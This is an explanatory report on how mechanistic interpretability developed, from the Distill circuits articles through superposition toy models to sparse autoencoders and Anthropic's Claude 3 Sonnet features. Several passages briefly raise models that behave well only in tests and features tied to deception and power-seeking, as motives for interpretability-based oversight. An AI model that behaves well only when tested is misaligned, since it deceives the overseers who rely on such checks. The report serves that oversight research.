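# How mechanistic interpretability built on itself, and whether other alignment research could do the same

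## What mechanistic interpretability studies, and what counts as building on earlier work

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers write the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, but nobody picks the final values or can simply read off from them what the program has learned. Researchers usually study such a system by giving it inputs and looking at the outputs. But two networks can give identical answers through quite different computations, one sound and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field.

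AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, motivates much of this work. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model behaves well in general or has only learned to behave well in tests. They are also interested in how the field grew. Between 2022 and 2025, one line of interpretability work went through several generations of methods, and different groups built on each other's results and code. Alignment researchers often complain that the rest of their field doesn't build on earlier work in this way.

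### The parts of a network

The smallest unit is the neuron. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation on that input. A layer is a set of neurons that receive the same list, and in a simple network the activations of one layer are the input to the next. A layer's activations can be seen as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as two parts of one to one part of another.

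Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding, which is the starting value of a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the running sum and adds the result to it. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers, unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. At the end, the model converts the sum at the last position into a score for every possible next token.

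Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer moves information from one position in the text to another, through several heads that work in parallel. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) consists of ordinary neurons and treats each position separately. If h is the stream before such a pair of layers, then

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next pair.

Suppose a model reads "She kept the warning in" and should predict "mind". Its stream holds only three numbers: one for the current token being "in", one for "kept" having occurred earlier, and one that raises the score of "mind". At the last position the embedding is (1, 0, 0). An attention head picks up "kept" from three words back and adds (0, 1, 0), which makes (1, 1, 0). A neuron in the MLP layer adds the first two numbers and subtracts 1. This gives 1, so the neuron adds (0, 0, 1) to the stream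 and "mind" becomes more likely. Without "kept", the neuron's sum would be 0 and it would add nothing. Real streams hold hundreds or tens of thousands of numbers, and the design doesn't reserve one number for one meaning.

### Features and circuits in an image classifier

People had looked inside neural networks for decades, language models included, but the line of work this report traces began with image models. In March 2020 a group at OpenAI began a series of articles in the online journal *Distill*. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) set out three claims and labelled them speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, which are properties of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear, that correspond to directions in a layer's activations (often to single neurons). The second is that weights connect features into circuits, small pieces of the network that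 carry out an identifiable computation. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

Distill planned to go through the roughly 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1, a well-known image classifier, one at a time. It invited anyone interested to help, published short articles on single circuits, and held discussions in an open chat channel.

The most prominent example was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each detector in the family prefers a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Olah and colleagues generated images to activate one of these neurons strongly, and the images showed curves. They also collected the photographs that activated it most, tested it on artificial curves, and rotated images until it stopped responding and the detector for a neighbouring orientation started. Then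 they examined the weights. The weights from a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer form a five-by-five grid, and the strong positive ones lie along the shape of the curve. Earlier detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the neuron. Finally, they set the weights by hand according to this account, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) is a full article on the same mechanism.

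The last of those tests matters most for what came later. An account of a circuit implies what will happen if someone edits the weights, so another researcher can disprove it. The evidence for the claim about different networks was much weaker. Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal because they had seen only a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, recur in several image models.

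### From images to language

Some of the same people continued the project at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, in which they tried to do for language models what the *Distill* articles had done for InceptionV1. They started with the smallest transformers they could build.

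Their main device depends on the fact that layers only add to the stream. Take a model with no layers at all. One matrix, W_E, turns the current token into its embedding, a second, W_U, turns the stream into scores, and the whole model is the product W_U W_E. It can learn which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack", and nothing else. Now put in one attention layer. Multiplied out, the model becomes a sum: the same direct term, plus one term for each head. What a head contributes from a given earlier token is

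A × W_U W_O W_V W_E

applied to that token. Here A is the share of the head's attention that falls on the token, and W_O W_V fixes what the head copies from it. The two parts are separable, so one can ask where a head attends and what it moves as different questions. A one-layer model of this kind amounts to a table of word pairs plus a table of patterns with a gap in them, like "kept … in mind". (A single head can learn that pattern without any help from an MLP neuron.)

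Models with a second attention layer develop a more interesting mechanism, the induction head. A head in the first layer adds information to each token about the token before it. A head in the second layer uses that information to find what followed the current token last time, and copies it. If a text contains the invented name "Vex Tarrow", the model will predict "Tarrow" after the next "Vex", even though the name never appeared in training.

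All this was for models with only attention layers. Elhage and colleagues had in mind large language models like GPT-3, which has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLPs. They reported much less success with MLPs and called leaving them out a major weakness of their work.

### The neurons that made no sense

The *Distill* group had already encountered the likely reason. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images that Olah and colleagues generated to excite it contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so it is not detecting some subtle feature that cats and cars share. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine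 one by one.

One layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, which combines windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car signal is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues inferred that such neurons arise because the network stores several features in the same neurons so that it needs fewer of them, and they named this superposition. Their interpretation of the evidence was challenged in 2026.

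Transformers looked worse in this respect. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and all of them have to communicate through it. Bereska and Gavves (2024) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that if every neuron had one meaning, understanding a network would come down to cataloguing its neurons and their connections. At the end of 2021, researchers had a good idea of what they would do with features but no general method for finding them.

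The field had no settled definition of features either, and still has none. Olah and colleagues counted any single number computed from the input as a feature, though in practice they meant a direction. Bereska and Gavves define features as units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Barez and colleagues require a geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on related behaviour. An object that meets one of these definitions might not meet the others.

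### What accumulation means

Critics of alignment research complain that talented newcomers tend to start new directions from their own intuitions, whereas in an older science they might have extended someone else's work. On this view, adding researchers adds directions but hardly shortens the time needed to finish any one of them. Gavin, who reviewed the field's research agendas, remarked that the active ones had changed completely in five years. Some people see little wrong with this, since it may be sensible to spread out when nobody knows which direction will succeed. Others think the complaint is too sweeping, and cite mechanistic interpretability as one of the counterexamples. It is worth checking whether that counterexample holds and, if it does, what made it possible.

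To check, one needs to know what to look for. A line of research accumulates to the extent that it shows four signs:

- A later result needs an earlier one: without it, the later authors would have had to do the earlier work themselves.
- A group other than the original authors uses the result.
- The reuse includes code, trained weights or data as well as ideas.
- Successors find errors in the earlier work and correct them.

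These come in degrees, and a piece of work can show one without the others. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website where the 2021 framework appeared, acknowledges that it draws heavily on the *Distill* articles. But Chris Olah was an author on both projects, and Elhage and colleagues found that transformers called for a rather different approach from InceptionV1. The later project mostly took its vocabulary and ambition from the earlier one. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* is a clear case of use by outsiders. It applied a method that Anthropic had published in 2025 to GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model, although Goodfire trained its own set of 589,824 features.

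Olah himself reworked the framework in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), describing it in terms of features, which he and his co-authors could not extract in 2021. The revision needed methods invented in between, so it is good evidence of dependence. It is weaker evidence of correction, because researchers revising their own work are a less severe check than other researchers with a reason to doubt it.

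A field can publish more papers without building on earlier work. If a hundred groups each propose a method, try it on examples they chose themselves, score it by their own measure and cite one another in the introduction, the next group still has to start from scratch.

The philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn used the term "normal science" for work in which a community shares its theories, instruments and model solutions, and can therefore add one solved puzzle to another. Before such agreement, rival schools spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals, and collective progress is rare, according to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on Kuhn. Olah and colleagues said in 2020 that this description fit interpretability, and Bereska and Gavves still called the field pre-paradigmatic four years later. So if one part of the field did build on its own earlier work in those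 years, it did so while the wider field lacked a consensus. Kuhn's account allows for this, because a single school can make progress in such a period, though with difficulty.

None of the four signs shows that a line of work is true. Kuhn went further and denied that solving more puzzles brings a science nearer to the truth, but one can accept the first point without taking that extreme position. Astronomers spent centuries refining Ptolemy's computation of planetary positions, one of Kuhn's examples of a model solution, even though it put the Earth in the wrong place. Olah and colleagues made a similar point by comparing their own three claims with three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Barez and colleagues say that nobody has yet rigorously proved interpretability's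 core hypotheses, including superposition.

Whether a field builds on its earlier work doesn't settle whether its findings are correct or useful. Correctness and usefulness are also separate. Ptolemy's tables were useful for predicting where a planet would be, even though they rested on a wrong premise, and a correct description of a circuit may not help anyone make a model safer.

### The main works in order

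- **March 2020.** Olah and colleagues open the *Distill* series with *Zoom In*. It runs until April 2021 and includes *Curve Circuits*.
- **December 2021.** Elhage and colleagues publish the transformer framework.
- **March 2022.** Anthropic's *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* explores whether induction heads are the main way in which language models learn from their prompt.
- **September 2022.** Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* studies the origin of polysemantic neurons in very small networks.
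- **September 2023.** *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* uses a small second network, the sparse autoencoder, to pull features out of a language model's activations.
- **October 2023.** Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* does the same for a one-layer transformer.
- **2024.** Sparse autoencoders reach models with billions of parameters. Researchers also introduce transcoders, sparse networks that imitate what a layer computes.
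- **March 2025.** Anthropic publishes *Circuit Tracing*, a method for following a model's computation on a single prompt, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which studies Claude 3.5 Haiku.
- **June 2026.** Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents a further variant of the sparse autoencoder, from researchers in the company's fellowship programme.

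## From superposition to sparse autoencoders, 2022 to 2023

At the end of 2021, superposition was a guess about why some neurons respond to unrelated things. Researchers had no good way to check it on a real network, because nobody knows in advance which features a real network represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues avoided this problem by building tiny networks and choosing the features themselves. Anthropic published their paper, *Toy Models of Superposition*, in September 2022. By October 2023, two teams had turned one of its suggestions into a method for extracting features from language models.

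### A network with known features

The input to the toy network is a list of n numbers, x. Each number stands for one feature, such as a mention of a particular person in a text. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then rebuild the original:

h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

In one line, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ W x + b). Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the smaller space. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and multiplying h = Wx by it measures how far h points along each feature's direction. The term b is a list of adjustable constants.

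Elhage and colleagues varied two properties of the features. Sparsity, S, is the probability that a feature is absent from an input. When it is present, it takes a random value between 0 and 1. Importance, I, is the weight on a feature's error. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features, so the same error adds more to the sum when the feature is more important.

The paper gave a reason to think that features in language are very sparse. Language models contain information about people who are only slightly famous, including several of its authors, and these people presumably come up less than once in a million tokens.

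### Three features in two dimensions

Take three equally important features, two dimensions, and b = 0. Three directions can't all be at right angles in a plane. The network could give two features a dimension each and drop the third, or it could spread all three evenly, 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose only feature 1 is present, so x = (1, 0, 0) and h = (1, 0). The dot products of h with the three feature directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative numbers are interference, which means false readings for features that aren't there. ReLU sets them to zero, so the output is (1, 0, 0), the same as x.

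If features 1 and 2 are both present, h is (0.5, 0.87). The measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so both features come back at half strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel, h is (0, 0) and the network recovers none of the features.

So the arrangement only fails when features coincide. If each is active 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide with probability

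3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or in about 0.7 percent of cases. If features are simply on or off, the average squared error from sharing is about 0.004 per input. Dropping the third feature and always guessing its average value costs about 0.048, twelve times as much. Sharing gets worse as the features become more common. Once each is active more than a third of the time, it is cheaper to drop one.

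This requires the ReLU, because without it the two −0.5s would stay in the output. Elhage and colleagues point out that a purely linear network never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

### What the larger toy networks did

One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were always present, the network stored only the five most important. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them by having some share dimensions. The sharing started among the less important features, in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions, and gradually spread to the most important ones.

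With two features and one dimension, the network can ignore one feature, with W = (1, 0) or (0, 1), or store both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss of each option at different levels of sparsity and importance, and found that the best option switches suddenly, which they called a phase change, by analogy with water turning to ice. Trained networks switched in much the same way.

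In another experiment, with 400 equal features and 30 dimensions, features settled into regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured the share of a dimension that feature i gets as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length one. In the 120-degree example this is 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, as one would expect when three features share two dimensions. The trained networks clustered at ⅔, at ½ (opposite pairs), at ¾ (tetrahedra) and at ⅖ (pentagons), with few features in between. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this was too elegant to carry over fully to real models.

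"Toy Models of Superposition" also added a ReLU to the middle of the network, which gave the hidden layer neurons. With dense inputs, each neuron represented a single feature. With very sparse inputs, all the neurons became polysemantic, and at intermediate levels of sparsity both kinds appeared in the same layer, as they do in InceptionV1. Another toy network computed the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, so networks could compute with features in superposition as well as store them.

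These experiments established that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are sparse, and that polysemantic neurons can result. They didn't establish that this had happened in InceptionV1 or any language model, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would generalise. Their main argument that the results might generalise was that they fitted what people already knew, such as that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably rarer. But this fit doesn't rule out other causes of polysemantic neurons, and within about a year Anthropic's own researchers had described one.

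### Three ways out, one of which failed

Elhage and colleagues wanted to deal with superposition for the sake of safety. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they might be able to show that certain circuits don't exist in it, for example that no deception-related feature takes part in a given computation. Their paper suggested three ways to get such a list: training models that have no superposition, finding the directions that stand for features in an ordinary model after training, or combining the two by changing the model just enough to make those directions easier to find.

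Superposition was easy to prevent in toy models by penalizing activations during training, though this reduced their accuracy. Finding the feature directions after training doesn't affect the model's performance, but it looked like a huge engineering problem because it would mean factoring a table of perhaps millions of neurons by billions of tokens without knowing how many features to look for.

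Anthropic spent a lot of time on the superposition-free models before giving up on them. It even tried models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, as Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Monosemanticity*. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

They explain the result with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Language models are trained to reduce this kind of loss, so training favours the polysemantic neuron, which fires for both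 A and B.

The argument also weakens the original diagnosis, because researchers had inferred superposition from polysemantic neurons, which can also occur without it. At the time, though, the practical lesson was to stop redesigning models and look for directions in existing ones.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Finding such directions was an old problem. In the 1990s the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field studied how to describe data as a sum of a few elements from a learned set with more elements than the data has dimensions. They asked whether the brain's primary visual cortex does the same. Neuroscientists call this sparse coding, computer scientists call it dictionary learning, and both had developed algorithms for it. In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a transformer language model. *Toy Models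 of Superposition* came later and gave a better reason to expect that the directions found by dictionary learning would be the network's own features.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a cheap, approximate way to do dictionary learning. It is a small network that trains on the activations of another network, which stays fixed. In the simplest version, from *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, x is now a list of activations from one place in a language model, and the SAE handles it in two steps:

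1. The encoder computes c = ReLU(M x + b). The matrix M has one row per dictionary entry, and there are usually more entries than numbers in x. Most of the numbers in c should be zero.
2. The decoder computes x̂ = Mᵀ c. This adds up the directions of the active entries, each multiplied by its number in c.

Training adjusts M and b, over millions of activations, to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ |cᵢ|

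The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, often called the L1 penalty, penalizes the dictionary's total activation, and α sets its strength. The SAE learns without labels or a list of concepts to find.

The 120-degree example shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the dictionary already contains the three directions and the activation to explain is (1, 0). The coefficients (1, 0, 0) rebuild it exactly, but so do (2, 1, 1) and infinitely many other combinations, because the three directions add up to zero. These all have a squared error of zero, but the penalty is lower for (1, 0, 0), whose coefficients total 1, than for (2, 1, 1), whose coefficients total 4. Each direction also has to have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller.

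The penalty also makes the SAE systematically underestimate how active features are. If the true coefficient is 2 and α is 1, the loss is (2 − c)² + c, which is smallest at c = 1.5. Later designs tried to remove this bias.

An SAE also assumes that features are directions. One early result seemed to contradict this. Researchers had trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and they could recover the position of the pieces from its activations with a small nonlinear network but not with a linear one. Chris Olah argued that the model might still be using directions, but for different features. In a comment published alongside the toy-model paper, Neel Nanda describes finding these directions. The model plays both sides, and it represents whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. When Nanda edited the activations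 along these directions, the model made moves that were legal on the edited board. This result covers only one model of one game, but it supports the assumption in a case where it could have proved false.

### The interim report of December 2022

Three months after the toy-model paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company, tried SAEs on the problem. They published their work in an interim research report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

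They began with invented data, where they knew the right answer. They picked random directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and made each data point a sum of a few of them. Some directions appeared more often than others, and some tended to appear together. After training an SAE on the data, they found the dictionary entry most similar to each true direction and averaged the similarities. With a suitable penalty, the SAE recovered nearly all the true directions, even when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary. This surprised them somewhat, because they had thought an SAE might well find directions that rebuilt the data accurately but weren't the ones that had generated it.

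The Conjecture team then turned to the MLP layers of a small six-layer transformer that they had trained on Wikipedia text. They didn't know the true directions here, so they needed indirect signs that a dictionary was the right size. One was entries that never activate, which had appeared on the invented data once the dictionary was too big. Another was whether dictionaries of different sizes found the same directions, since the team reasoned that incorrect dictionaries were unlikely to agree. On the language model, every entry activated even in the largest dictionaries, and dictionaries of different sizes often disagreed. The team couldn't tell whether they had found real features, and suspected that their SAEs were too small or undertrained.

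They released the report anyway so that others could start on the problem. They also gave a very tentative estimate that the model, whose residual stream had 256 dimensions, stored over 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing the number because many readers took it too seriously despite the caveats.

### Language models in the autumn of 2023

Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs, Robert Huben and Sharkey got SAEs to work on real language models in September 2023. They used two small open-weight models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and mostly studied the residual stream, which has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M. Their dictionaries had between half and eight times as many entries as the residual stream had dimensions. A training run took less than an hour on one GPU.

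To score features in bulk, Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure from OpenAI. GPT-4 reads a few passages on which a feature is active and writes a short description. GPT-3.5 uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the actual activations. The first five features in one dictionary scored from −0.11, for a feature described as actions by a subject or object, to 0.57, for one described as the number 5 and, to a lesser extent, personal names. These scores aren't impressive, but on average SAE features scored well above random directions, the stream's own dimensions, and the directions from two standard statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in deeper layers and was minimal in the last.

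Scores of this kind are weaker evidence than they seem. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that measures of SAE quality are broadly similar for trained transformers and transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. An SAE may be picking up structure in the text that carries over into the activations of almost any network. Changing a feature and observing what the model does is more informative than these scores.

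Cunningham and colleagues also did this. One test used a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to someone, which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran the sentence again with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", and copied some of the feature activations from that run into the first. Moving the model's output towards that of the "Vanessa" sentence took fewer and smaller edits with SAE features than with principal components. In another test, they removed a feature that responds to certain apostrophes, which mainly made a following "s" less likely.

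The dictionaries left out a lot of the information in the activations. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, meaning it was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. The method also worked less well on MLP layers, where more than half the entries in some dictionaries were hardly ever active.

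Anthropic's paper followed in October. Bricken and colleagues studied a much simpler model in much more detail. Their transformer had a single layer with 512 MLP neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activations, and concentrated on one with 4,096 entries.

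Bricken and colleagues had tried several classic dictionary-learning algorithms before settling on SAEs. SAEs work better on very large datasets, and the team also worried that the classic algorithms were so powerful that they might extract information from the activations that the network itself can't use. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so it can probably extract about the same information as the network can.

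Bricken and colleagues' main example is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. When they set the feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron would have revealed the feature, since the neuron that tracked it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. They also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and ran an SAE on it, which produced a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original.

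This is better evidence than an average score, because each check could have come out differently. The SAE was trained only on activations, so it had no information about how the feature affects the model's output. But the features checked this way were cherry-picked, by the paper's own description. Unlike most features, Arabic script and DNA sequences are easy to define in terms of characters.

Bricken and colleagues also looked for a single number to measure the quality of an SAE, but didn't find a satisfactory one. They relied on reading through features, counting how many were in use, checking the reconstruction error and returning to toy data with known answers.

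### Who relied on whom

The later work clearly used the earlier work, though it relied less on Conjecture's interim report than on the toy-model paper. Cunningham and colleagues say that they build on the Conjecture report and that it motivated their project. But Sharkey himself estimates that the report saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months, and Anthropic could easily have done the same experiments itself. Bricken and colleagues start from the toy-model paper's three ways of dealing with superposition and report how they turned out. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) used the toy-model approach again in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, for a problem that came up when researchers tried to trace whole circuits.

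Two groups showed separately that the SAE approach works on language models, but they didn't discover the approach independently. Trenton Bricken had commented on the Conjecture report before it came out, and one of its appendices tests an idea from his earlier research. By June 2023 he had also replicated the report's toy result at Anthropic, according to *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a replication by other researchers. Bricken and colleagues nevertheless describe the early reports as independent investigations prompted by the toy models, though they call their own method similar to Sharkey's. In their work on language models, the two teams used different models and different layers, and published within weeks of each other. Bricken and colleagues cite the results on multilayer models as a reason to think that their own findings aren't peculiar to a one-layer transformer.

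Before the toy-model paper came out, outside researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI had each reproduced some of its experiments. They wrote their own code from the description in a draft, so a bug in Anthropic's code can't explain the results they reproduced. Cunningham and colleagues' project was less independent of the Conjecture work it built on, because Sharkey, who had co-written Conjecture's interim report, supervised it, but none of the other four had helped write that report.

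Groups shared much less code at this stage, so a group that wanted to use another's idea usually had to reimplement it. Elhage and colleagues released notebooks for the core figures. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so the June 2023 replication included a new version on GitHub. Cunningham and colleagues published their code. Anthropic let readers browse the features of 90 dictionaries and added an appendix of advice on training SAEs.

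People found and fixed errors in this work. Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the case of two features in one dimension and found a solution that Elhage and colleagues had missed, in which both features point the same way. Sharkey had divided the L1 penalty by the size of the dictionary, which made good settings needlessly hard to find. As Sharkey remembers it, Logan Riggs spotted this while working on the September 2023 paper. Readers also pointed out earlier research missing from the toy-model paper, and Elhage and colleagues added it to the online version.

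None of these corrections addressed the premise that language models store more features than they have neurons. Bricken and colleagues found thousands of directions in a layer of 512 neurons, as superposition would predict, but researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and a larger one can produce more directions whatever the network is doing. Cunningham and colleagues got good interpretability scores even from dictionaries with fewer entries than the residual stream has dimensions. They also found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, in which no number of active features stood out as right, and took this as some evidence against a single correct way to divide up the activations. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models really consist of features or features are just a convenient description.

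## How three laboratories improved the same autoencoder in 2024

By the start of 2024, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had produced readable features from small language models, but researchers knew of several problems with them. The L1 penalty, which keeps most dictionary entries at zero, also distorts the active ones. Some entries never activate. It was also unclear whether the method would work on models as large as the ones companies sell. Over the next few months, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published work on these problems a few weeks apart, and they tested each other's designs alongside their own. This episode resembles ordinary cumulative science more than any other in this line of research.

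### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty makes an SAE underestimate how active its features are, a bias that researchers call shrinkage. If a feature's true value is 1, the penalty has a strength of 0.2 and the SAE gives the feature the value a, the loss is

(1 − a)² + 0.2a

which is smallest at a = 0.9. The penalty takes off the same 0.1 whatever the true value is. A feature of 0.5 comes out as 0.4, and a feature of 0.1 or less disappears.

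Researchers wanted to limit the number of active features. But training works by small adjustments that follow a slope, and a count has no slope because it stays the same until a feature switches on or off. They used the L1 penalty instead, which limits how strongly features activate. In early 2024, Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey drew attention to the shrinkage this causes and proposed correcting for it after training.

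### Error against the number of active features

To show that a repair worked, the laboratories compared SAEs on two numbers. The first, called L0, is the average number of features active on a token. The second measures how much the reconstruction loses, either as squared error or as the damage to the language model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

Neither number means much alone, because an SAE can nearly always reduce its error by using more features. If one SAE has an error of 0.20 with 50 active features and another has 0.15 with 80, it isn't clear which design is better. So researchers train each design several times at different levels of sparsity and plot error against L0. A design is better by this measure if its error is lower at every L0.

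The scale requires no labelled data and no agreement on what a feature is, and it works for any design that describes activations as a sum of a few directions. Groups with different ideas could therefore share it easily. But the numbers can't be compared across papers, because they depend on the model, layer, dictionary size and training data, so each group had to retrain its competitors' designs under its own conditions.

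### Separating detection from measurement

In April 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, presented DeepMind's first repair. An ordinary SAE's encoder does two jobs at once: it decides which features are present and estimates how strong they are. The penalty is needed for the first job and only does harm in the second. A Gated SAE therefore splits them. Leaving out a centring term, its encoder computes

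f(x) = 1[W_gate x + b_gate > 0] × ReLU(W_mag x + b_mag)

The first factor is 1 for features that the gate lets through and 0 for the rest, and the second is the estimate of strength. The penalty applies only to the gate. A step from 0 to 1 has no slope either, so training penalizes the raw value inside the brackets instead. An extra loss term measures how well the gate's raw values rebuild the activation by themselves. The gate and the strength estimate share most of their weights, so the design adds only two parameters per feature.

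To make the comparison fairer, DeepMind gave the ordinary SAEs dictionaries 50 percent larger, because the Gated SAEs' extra loss term increases the compute for each training step by up to 50 percent. The Gated SAEs still did better on Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and a one-layer model chosen to stay close to Anthropic's 2023 experiment. They typically needed about half as many active features for a similar reconstruction.

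Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tested whether the gated SAE's features were easier to understand. Raters who didn't know which kind of SAE each feature came from marked 342 features as interpretable, uninterpretable or in between. Gated features scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.06), and the researchers concluded only that the two kinds were comparable.

They also checked whether shrinkage explained the improvement by freezing the directions of a trained ordinary SAE and retraining only the part that sets the strengths. This removed the shrinkage but achieved only a small part of the gain. OpenAI ran a similar test on its own design two months later and also closed only part of the gap. The penalty had evidently made the SAE learn worse directions, which correcting the strengths could not fix.

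### A dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic kept the ordinary design and made it much bigger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the company was selling at the time. Hoagy Cunningham, who had led the September 2023 work on Pythia, was a co-author. The team trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations.

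Finding good settings for dictionaries of this size by trial and error was impractical. Templeton and colleagues trained many smaller SAEs and found that the loss fell predictably as computing power grew, if they split that power in the best way between dictionary size and training time. They used this relationship to plan the largest run. The loss combined reconstruction error and the L1 penalty, so they were planning with much the same measures that DeepMind had used to compare designs.

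Some features responded to quite abstract concepts, such as sarcasm or errors in code. Many responded to a concept in several languages and in pictures, even though the SAE had only seen activations from text. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activations of each example feature matched its concept, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Templeton and colleagues reported that the bridge feature's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included references to other bridges and tourist attractions.

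In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and the model's replies began to focus on the bridge (*Golden Gate Claude*). This shows that the feature's direction affects what the model writes, but it tests the feature only at an extreme. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Anthropic's own ratings, the feature was irrelevant to the bridge at a typical level of activation. The name fits the feature's strongest activations and may describe little of what it does at other levels. Anthropic later described these experiments as qualitative in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024).

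The paper also reported features related to deception, power-seeking, flattery and dangerous biology. The researchers warned against reading much into them, because a model needs some representation of lying to understand a story about a liar. They also said their list of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether it captured what the model computes.

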